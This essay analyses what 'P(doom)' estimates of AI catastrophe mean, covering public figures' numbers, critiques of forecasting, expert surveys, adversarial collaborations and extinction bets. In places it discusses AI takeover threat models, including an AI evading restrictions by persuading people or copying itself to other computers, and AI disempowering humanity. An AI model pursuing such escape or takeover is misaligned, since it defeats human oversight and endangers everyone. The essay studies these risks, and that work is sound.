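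The term is just as unclear about which outcomes count as doom. In *Taboo P(doom)*, Barnard complains that it covers both the death of everyone and a future in which lives are very good but humanity misses 99.99% of the value it could have had. He thinks these dangers plausibly call for different interventions.

A reader of Barnard's post noticed another ambiguity. P(doom) usually means the probability that a bad outcome *will happen*, but it can sound like the probability that one is *inevitable*. If there is a 20% chance of disaster, including a 5% chance of one that nobody could prevent, the other 15% is the chance that people fail to stop a disaster they could have stopped. Anyone who takes the 20% as the chance that we are already doomed will see much less point in trying to prevent disaster.

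A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some low forecasts may already allow for governments restricting the technology. It would be a mistake to use those forecasts as a reason not to restrict it.

### What public figures have said

These are recent values from five well-known people in the field.

| Speaker | Probability | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
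| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | P(doom), no definition reported | none reported |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026 | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none named |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | about 50% | human extinction | none reported |

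Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger, and Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes Hinton. Windows Central reported Amodei's answer, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the figures for Nanda and Irving.

Only Hubinger's figure comes with both a clear outcome and a deadline, and journalists still changed the deadline. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (Fortune, 2026). Hubinger's own phrase was "within the next decade", which from September 2026 most naturally runs to 2036. Both The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, reported this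 as a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the changed deadline more than doubles the estimated risk for that period.

Hubinger's figure is also a joint probability. MyJoyOnline reports that he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about AI that can improve itself. If he thinks such AI has a 90% chance of arriving within the decade, and expects no other AI to kill everyone, his conditional probability is a little over 11%. If he puts the chance of its arrival at 30%, his conditional probability is over 33%.

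Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" doesn't define how bad an outcome must be, so even someone who could see the future couldn't say whether it had come true. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026) asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* which outcomes are similarly bad. Nate Soares was more specific, telling Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying".

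Leaving out the number doesn't solve the problem either. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He specifies the outcome and time horizon more clearly than Amodei does, but "meaningful" could mean 1% or 40%.

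King would use probabilities only with listeners who understand them, and only if the speaker defines the events. With everyone else he would use ordinary language, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." He thinks most people find probabilities strange, and that attaching them to another strange claim leads people to reject both. This is plausible, but he offers it as speculation. Ordinary language allows the kind of misunderstanding that occurred at Positronics, where "quite likely" meant 60% to one man and 90% to another.

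Defenders of P(doom) reply that even a rough number is a useful start to a conversation. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a figure above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball gave one below 0.1%, which makes it much easier to see why they want different policies. Since the choice among King's readings can change one person's answer tenfold, a gap between 10% and 20% may reflect only different readings. A gap between 0.1% and 30% is harder to explain that way, although it could still arise if one person means extinction and the other means any future that falls far short of the best. The vagueness of P(doom) is therefore a good reason to ask what the speaker means, but not to refuse all numbers.

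### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to a probability of doom even if doom were clearly defined. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability needs to be justified before people should accept it. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. Likewise, they argue, a government that bans the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk has to justify that figure to the people the ban disadvantages. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a figure and reject all three.

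*Induction* means estimating a probability from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. They admit that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, for example, suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could be treated as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. But extinction by AI is much less like anything in the past than a Greek exit would have been.

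*Deduction* means calculating a probability from a trusted theory. For asteroids, scientists can use data on thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones hit the Earth, and physics to work out what size would cause a global catastrophe. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids. The estimates also don't address the chance of losing control of AI.

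The only remaining basis for a probability of doom is subjective judgement, and the judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The Irish Times reports that the philosopher Carissa Véliz told readers the forecasts are scattered because "we are clueless". But she also thought the superforecasters were probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about how large the risk is.

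Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can't earn trust through their record on other questions, because someone who is good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting alien landings. They also argue that an ordinary record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another also knows it but never reports less than 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

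That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events less likely than 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or about a thousand if every question were about such an event. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate their case when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. But their doubt about whether skill carries over still applies, because even a perfect record on a thousand rare floods and plane crashes wouldn't show that the forecaster understood superintelligence.

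They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more drawn to forecasting. They leave aside reasons for underestimating the risk because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks developers are risking other people's lives could reasonably put the burden on the developers.

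Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that these particular probabilities have too little basis. Some replies miss this point. The host of Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), for example, accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability is a degree of belief and doesn't require a long run of similar cases. In a preface to their 2026 repost on AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that quantitative forecasting is good in general and that they aren't trying to make safety advocates stop using probabilities. They want policymakers to understand that no validated method produced the numbers. This seems right, and some people who give such numbers would agree. Harford notes that Hinton, in the same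 interview where he called 10% "not unreasonable", said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Models that may be too complex to solve

Perhaps someone could supply the missing theory. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test one well-known argument for extinction. The argument is that an extremely powerful AI pursuing almost any goal would destroy humanity, because people can't specify their values perfectly and the AI could use nearly everything on Earth as a resource.

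They compare the task to judging whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If someone argues that it will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon is useless for checking the argument, however accurate it is in other ways. By the same reasoning, a model of AI extinction has to meet several conditions:

- Its designers must have tried to make it reasonably accurate.
- It can't treat "human" or "harm" as ready-made concepts. If the AI simply had a "help" button and a "harm" button, the problem of specifying values would disappear.
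- The AI must be able to take apart or alter almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have some way around restrictions. If people drew a chalk circle around a robot and told it to stay inside, it might persuade someone to act for it, copy itself to another computer or rub out the chalk.

Each condition makes the model more complex, and to prove anything with it, experts would also have to find the AI's best strategy and show that it is the best, or nearly so. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world. The alternative is to experiment, but that may require building increasingly powerful AI and so create the danger under study. Kovarik and his co-authors conclude that current scientific methods *might* be unable to detect the risk of extinction by AI, whether or not the risk is real.

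This is a reason to think that the theory Narayanan and Kapoor find missing won't arrive soon. It doesn't prove that a manageable model is impossible or show that the risk is low. Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers might learn a good deal by splitting the problem up. For instance, they could use one model to study whether an AI with a slightly wrong goal damages its surroundings, and another to study whether it gets around restrictions. Even a full proof of the argument wouldn't produce a P(doom), because the argument assumes unlimited power to pursue a goal. Forecasters would still have to estimate how much power is enough and how likely it is that anybody will build an AI that has it.

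### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments have to act without such a theory, and defenders of forecasting argue that any decision implies a probability, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a restriction on AI costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. With p for the probability of the disaster, the restriction is worth its expected cost if:

p × 0.5 × 1,000 > 1

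This is true when p is above 0.2%, so a government that accepts the other figures but rejects the restriction is acting as though p were below 0.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements too. They call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also remark that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, about a thousand times the highest figure they would accept for that label. That puts their limit at about 0.015%, so they evidently find rough numbers useful for telling optimists from pessimists.

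The reply shows that nobody can avoid a rough judgement, but it doesn't make anyone's figure reliable. It also shows that a government may not need an exact figure. A risk researcher who commented on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends working out the decision thresholds before estimating p(doom). If the threshold is 0.2%, the decision is the same whether the risk is 2% or 17%. Another of Hanania's commenters thought the policies should be very similar at either figure anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader who challenged them sensibly added that the policies should also be good if the risk is high.

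The threshold depends on the other numbers. If the disaster would cost a billion units instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.0000002%, and even a tiny probability would justify the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence is. The claim that the restriction would halve the risk is also hard to check, because we would need to know what would happen without it. Another reader of their essay observed that we can calculate the danger from asteroids if people do nothing. AI, however, would not exist if people did nothing. Developers also try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that work, so it is unclear what a world without safety efforts would look like.

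Even an accurate probability can leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. Harford describes planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% would still have to find out whether to worry more about terrorists making viruses or about AI improving itself.

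One response to the lack of past cases is to break the question into parts. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where past statistics supply the odds, from uncertainty, where there are none. In a comment Jhrosenberg posted in an online discussion of nuclear war, a collaborator named Peter accepted that nuclear war is close to a textbook case of uncertainty, but thought that breaking the problem into pieces makes forecasting easier and moves it "closer to risk". For example, he expected a conventional war to come before a nuclear one, and there have been many conventional wars to count.

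AI catastrophe also has early steps that can be counted, such as AI systems breaking into computers without permission. The final step, from serious damage to the permanent defeat of humanity, has no precedent, even when the question is divided. If the early steps have a 10% probability based on statistics, and estimates of the final step range from 0.1% to 50%, the total ranges from 0.01% to 5%, which is still a 500-fold range. Dividing the question does at least show which step causes the disagreement, as it did with Carlsmith's fifth premise.

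## How much of the disagreement comes from the definition of doom

A single forecaster's P(doom) can more than double depending on how doom is defined. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave three probabilities that a journalist could have quoted as his P(doom): 22% that there is an AI takeover, 20% that most humans die and 46% that humanity irreversibly damages its future.

He defined a takeover as AI systems governing the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people, which needn't involve killing anyone. The other two figures cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and he thought nearly all of the takeover risk fell in those years too. His wording leaves it unclear whether the figures are conditional on powerful AI, but the difference is small for anyone almost certain it will arrive.

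The three figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Christiano's 46% is the sum of three risks that don't overlap: 22% for takeover, 9% for most humans dying in some other way (such as a more destructive war), and 15% for ruining the future by other means (such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments). Of the 22% for takeover, 15 points come from AI systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that those AIs build later. The 20% for most humans dying consists of the same 9% plus 11% for deaths caused by a takeover.

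| | Most humans die | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| **Total** | **20%** | **26%** | **46%** |

The 11% for takeovers that most people survive comes from subtraction and is slightly unreliable. As one reader noticed, the table counts only deaths in the first ten years, so a takeover that killed most people in the twelfth year would be in the wrong cell. Christiano also admitted he was imprecise about the 9%. By "most" he meant more than half, but he had treated a disaster that kills most people as about as likely as extinction.

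Christiano's probability of doom can therefore range from 11%, if doom means a takeover that kills most people, to 46%, if it means any irreversible damage, a fourfold difference without any change in his beliefs. He also said that his answer to the same question might be 33% one day and 66% another, and that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. His September 2026 warning, which Chivers reported, is hard to compare with these figures because it covers the danger from today onward instead of from the arrival of powerful AI.

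Several readers compared their own forecasts with Christiano's. One put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80 to 90% and had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. It was actually 46%. If we take 85% for the reader and 20% for what the reader thought Christiano believed, the correction narrows the gap from 65 points to 39. Two-fifths of the apparent disagreement therefore came from misunderstanding which question Christiano was answering.

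Another reader gave 24% for takeover, 15 to 20% for everyone dying and 31% for doom. The two men almost agreed about takeover, and most of the difference between 31% and 46% comes from disasters that don't involve one. This reader thought such disasters unlikely because he considered the world very robust. But he had set aside 33% for futures that fit none of his categories. If half of those turned out badly, his total for doom would be about 47%, close to the other man's 46%.

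In a third exchange, a reader thought disaster at least 95% likely if governments and companies failed to respond effectively. Christiano replied that he would give takeover perhaps a 50% chance if nobody made any policy effort to prevent it, and he thought the two of them really disagreed. The reader then explained that he had meant a case where whatever people try turns out to be insufficient. Disaster follows almost by definition from that assumption, so a good part of the gap between 50% and 95% may have come from the two assuming different conditions.

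### An adversarial collaboration

Christiano's numbers show only how far one person's answer moves. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute put several questions to two groups who disagreed strongly. Its earlier tournament had ended with superforecasters and AI experts still disagreeing widely. The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute published the full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in 2024.

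Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected their estimates to be above 10%. The initial gap between the groups therefore reflects how the organisers chose them. The organisers wanted to learn why the gap existed and whether it would shrink over eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

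The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study counted only two things as an existential catastrophe:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse". Either world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or the population stays below one million. This has to begin before 2100 and last for at least a million years without a break.

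This definition excludes outcomes where AI rules over humans who are alive and prosperous, along with most of the 26% in Christiano's table where most people survive. The narrow definition affected at least one forecast. Six of the concerned participants lowered their figures during the project, and one of them did so after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which would also be a bad outcome.

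The sceptics' median went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, rather than because of anything the sceptics had told them. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups still didn't overlap.

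The organisers also asked about less extreme disasters, such as whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Another set of questions covered a wider range of harms over the next thousand years: extinction that AI causes intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse; a 50% fall in population because of misaligned AI; and human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

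| What AI causes | Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 points |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity | by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 points |
| Any of the wider set of harms | 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

The last row uses a wider definition of doom than the first and also covers a much longer period, so we can't tell from these two rows which change brought the two groups closer to agreement.

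The middle row gives some evidence of how much the definition matters, because it relaxes the definition and keeps the deadline. The groups' forecasts move closer together as a ratio, which falls from 167 to 32, but the difference in percentage points grows by half. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about more than whether a few humans would survive an AI catastrophe.

The length of the period probably matters a great deal. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. If the sceptics had spread their 30% perfectly evenly, and the concerned group had put three-quarters of its 40% before 2100, the forecasts for that shorter period would be about 2.3% and 30%, even under the wide definition. The groups would then be nearly as far apart in percentage points as they were on the death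 of 60% of humanity. These shares are invented, and the true ones may be quite different. Still, one sceptic said his view of the risk would change substantially if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

An interviewer who asked these people for a P(doom) without defining it could even conclude that the sceptics were more worried than the concerned group. A sceptic thinking of the wide set of harms would say 30%, while a concerned participant thinking of extinction by 2100 would say 20%.

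### Arrival or aftermath

The two groups gave similar probabilities that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If each group's medians are treated as one person's beliefs, and only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the conditional probability of catastrophe is 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% ÷ 90%) and 23% for the concerned (20% ÷ 88%). Under these assumptions, almost all of the gap between the groups is in P(bad | T).

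That depends on using this definition of powerful AI as the condition. Some sceptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

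If a catastrophe requires this displacement, and a typical sceptic gives the displacement a 2% chance by 2100 while a typical concerned participant gives it 80%, their conditional probabilities of catastrophe are 6% and 25%. The ratio between their forecasts falls from 167 to about 4, and the rest of the disagreement is about timing. The sceptics accept that very capable AI is coming this century but doubt that it will soon be running the world. A forecaster could reasonably count that doubt as part of either the event or the outcome.

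The remaining disagreement doesn't seem to come from confusion about words. The participants shared a written definition, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to the danger and how hard it would be for an AI to kill people in remote places.

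### The surveys of AI researchers

Both groups in the collaboration were small and hand-picked. The research project AI Impacts surveyed much larger samples of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the third survey, which collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. The survey's questions were almost identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in wording can't explain much of the difference in answers between years.

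Manifold's traders were betting on future answers to a conditional question. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible impacts. The worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example. In 2023 the median for that impact was 5%, and a minority who gave very large figures raised the mean to 9%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

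Other questions drop the assumption about high-level machine intelligence and describe the outcome more precisely. AI Impacts wrote three versions and gave each respondent one at random.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 10% | 19.4% |
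| Will future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question is narrower than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment. The narrower event can't be more probable, yet it got the higher median and mean. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and if those views were consistent, the narrower question should have received a lower or equal figure. Some of the difference may be chance. The difference also fits a well-known tendency to find a disaster more believable when the question supplies a cause.

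The jump in the median exaggerates the difference. People usually answer in round numbers, so the median can move from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. The means are a better guide here, and they differ by about 3 percentage points.

The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% in the five-way question, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 14 to 19% in the other three. The answers came largely from the same people, since nearly all respondents answered the five-way question and most also answered one of the others. The gap is puzzling because the five-way question assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists. Anyone who thinks that permanent disempowerment is extremely bad, and that only such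 machines could cause it, should give "extremely bad" at least as high a probability as extinction or disempowerment. Perhaps some researchers don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad, or think that weaker AI could cause it. The format may also matter, since people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes will probably assign less to the last one than people asked about a single outcome.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the framing of the questions itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He also objected that some questions require respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will be developed, which not every researcher expects.

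His second complaint is logically weaker, because a person can say what would follow from an event without expecting the event to happen. It applies better to newspapers that quote the answer and leave out the assumption. The control question gives the first complaint some support, since a few extra words seem to have raised the mean by about 3 points. Refusals like Dietterich's could also skew the sample, because if people who find the questions alarmist don't respond, the respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated the survey's robustness because they misunderstand its method.

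The fourth survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, while the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median probably doubled because a modest number of people moved from below 10% to 10% or more. With all three wordings of the question pooled, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

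The median date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for full automation of every occupation from 2116 to 2098. Earlier arrival alone doesn't explain the higher risk, because the general question has no deadline.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. With so few replies, the mean of 18% could be far from the mean for everyone invited. Nobody knows how the other 90% would have answered, but if they had averaged 5%, the overall mean would be about 6%.

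The spread within the survey is more informative than its average. Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, even though they had all read nearly the same sentence. The words "similarly permanent and severe" leave some room for interpretation, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Whether disempowerment counts

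AI Impacts put extinction and disempowerment into a single question, but many people distinguish the two. In one informal poll, about 80% of 21 respondents (roughly 17 people) said they didn't count disempowerment as doom. The sample was small and the respondents chose to answer, so the poll is weak evidence of what the public thinks. But it shows that other people share Anna's narrow definition, so a listener who uses Ben's can't assume that a speaker does too.

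Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, avoided the word "doom" in a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk. His first question asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been because of too little technical research on AI safety. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave a median of 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

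Those answers are consistent, because AI systems might act against their makers' intentions even if humanity had done all the research anyone wanted. But "drastically less than it could have been" is a very broad standard, like Yudkowsky's 20% threshold, so a respondent could answer 30% while expecting hardly anyone to die.

Some people in AI safety argue that forecasters who give a low P(doom) often see a high probability of permanent disempowerment. Someone who puts doom at 10%, meaning extinction, may think that AI systems will almost certainly take over and probably keep humans as comfortable dependants, while listeners take the figure to mean a 90% chance that things go well. Others reply that this is a fair use of the word "doom", since a future in which people live well without being in charge isn't a catastrophe. Forecasters who give low figures differ in whether they expect disempowerment.

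The definition of doom would explain part of the disagreement in Christiano's case. If he had reported only his 20% chance that most humans die, an audience would have taken the other 80% for safety, though 26 points of it, or about a third, were irreversibly damaged futures. The definition seems to explain little about the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's six premises. The product of their medians was already down to 0.5% before the sixth premise, which is about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Those figures suggest that they thought a takeover by 2070 was unlikely, rather than that they expected a peaceful one and wouldn't call it doom. For the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, the time limit matters more. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, which a forecast that stops at 2100 leaves out under any definition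 of doom.

### What is left when the definitions match

Using the same definition of doom sometimes nearly removes a disagreement. One of Christiano's readers compared his own P(doom) of about 60% with the roughly 12% given by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. On extinction by 2050, however, Buterin said at least 9% and the reader said 10%. They largely agree about extinction in the next few decades, so most of their disagreement is about the other outcomes that doom might include.

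A large gap can also remain when two groups are asked nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general AI Impacts question for the audience of a talk at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60% and its mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the researchers in 2023. The organisers had changed the question slightly, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offering ranges instead of a blank box, and more than two years had passed since the researchers' survey. People who go to a talk about existential risk are also more worried about it than most.

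The same goes for professionals. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for nearly the same outcome with no deadline. A deadline should lower the estimate, so the summit's attendees seem to expect worse, although news in the 14 months between the surveys may explain some of the difference.

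How much of a gap between two forecasts comes from their definitions therefore depends on the size of the gap. Christiano's answers vary fourfold with the definition alone, so two public figures who say 10% and 40% may agree about the future. Extending the period to a thousand years can change the answers far more. Together with the wider definition, it raised the sceptics' median 250-fold, from 0.12% to 30%, only 10 points below the concerned group's.

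The two sides still gave forecasts of 0.12% and 20% when they answered the same written question with the same deadline, so the definition of doom doesn't explain that gap. They disagree about what will happen this century, especially how soon AI will be powerful enough to push humans aside and whether people will manage to stop it.

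## What bets and market prices can say about an outcome that may never pay out

When one group gives a disaster a 0.12% chance and another gives it 20%, an economist will usually suggest that they bet. On an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens. If a share trades at 20 cents, traders presumably think the event has about a 20% chance, since anyone who thought it more likely could expect to profit by buying. This reasoning fails for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect.

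### Doom shares and survival shares

Suppose an exchange sells a "doom" share, which pays $1 in 25 years if AI has killed everyone by then. Someone who is 90% sure of doom has no more reason to hold it than someone who is 1% sure, because it pays out only if both are dead. A trader might buy one hoping to resell it after alarming news, but whoever holds it last gets nothing.

A "survival" share pays $1 in 25 years if people are still alive. At an interest rate of 3% a year, a government bond that pays $1 in 25 years costs about 48 cents. The bond's payout is also worth something only if people are alive to spend it, so a saver should pay the same for either, however likely she thinks doom is. A share price of 48 cents therefore doesn't imply a 52% chance of doom. Fear of doom might make her save less, which would lower both prices, but ordinary impatience might do the same.

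A market can show a small chance of extinction even if no trader fears it, because anyone betting against it would have to wait years for a small return. In September 2024, a list on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2030?* showed a 7% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. A trader who thought this impossible could have bought "no" at 93 and collected 100 a little over five years later. That is a return of about 1.4% a year, a poor reward for waiting even in play money.

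Money can also lose its value in futures that people survive. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that a payout might be worth nothing in a post-scarcity economy, where everyone can already have whatever they want. In a famine, by contrast, a dollar could matter much more than it does today. Suppose an outcome has probability p, and a dollar is worth m times as much after it as it would be otherwise. For each dollar that a safe bond costs, a share that pays only in that outcome should cost about:

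pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

If every trader gives the outcome a 10% chance, the price still depends on m.

| Bad outcome, with a 10% chance | Value of a dollar (m) | Price of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors are poor and hungry | 3 | 25 cents |
| Survivors are about as rich as they would have been | 1 | 10 cents |
| AI rules over very rich humans | 0.1 | 1 cent |
| Extinction, or a regime that cancels all contracts | 0 | nothing |

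Comfortable AI rule, the future that Ben fears and Anna accepts, would therefore look unlikely on an exchange even if traders expected it.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky's loan

A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays first, because the pessimist can then use the money before the world ends. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the worry about AI fanciful, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

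Caplan and Yudkowsky settled most of the hard cases in advance. Caplan wins if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth, even under AI rule. Yudkowsky accepted this, although he wrote that he really cares about what happens to the resources of the wider universe. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, but he would have almost no chance of collecting. He remarks that, for this reason, he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

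Yudkowsky breaks even if the $100, plus the return he could earn on it, equals the repayment he expects to make. With i for the yearly return above inflation and p for his probability of doom by 2030:

100 × (1 + i)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p)

| Yearly return above inflation | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, the $100 would double in 13 years. Caplan therefore sees the wager mainly as a bet that real rates will stay below that level.

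If Yudkowsky discounts the future at 5% a year, his acceptance shows that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 6%, but not whether he put it at 7% or 99%. Caplan could have learned more by raising the repayment until Yudkowsky refused. At the same discount rate, someone who was 90% sure of doom should be willing to promise to repay up to about $1,900, and someone who was 99% sure, about $19,000.

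We can infer even less about Caplan's own beliefs from his acceptance. If he would otherwise have put the $100 into bonds, extinction would have made the bonds worthless too. So a saver who gave doom a 50% chance should have been just as willing to lend on these terms, as long as they paid more than bonds.

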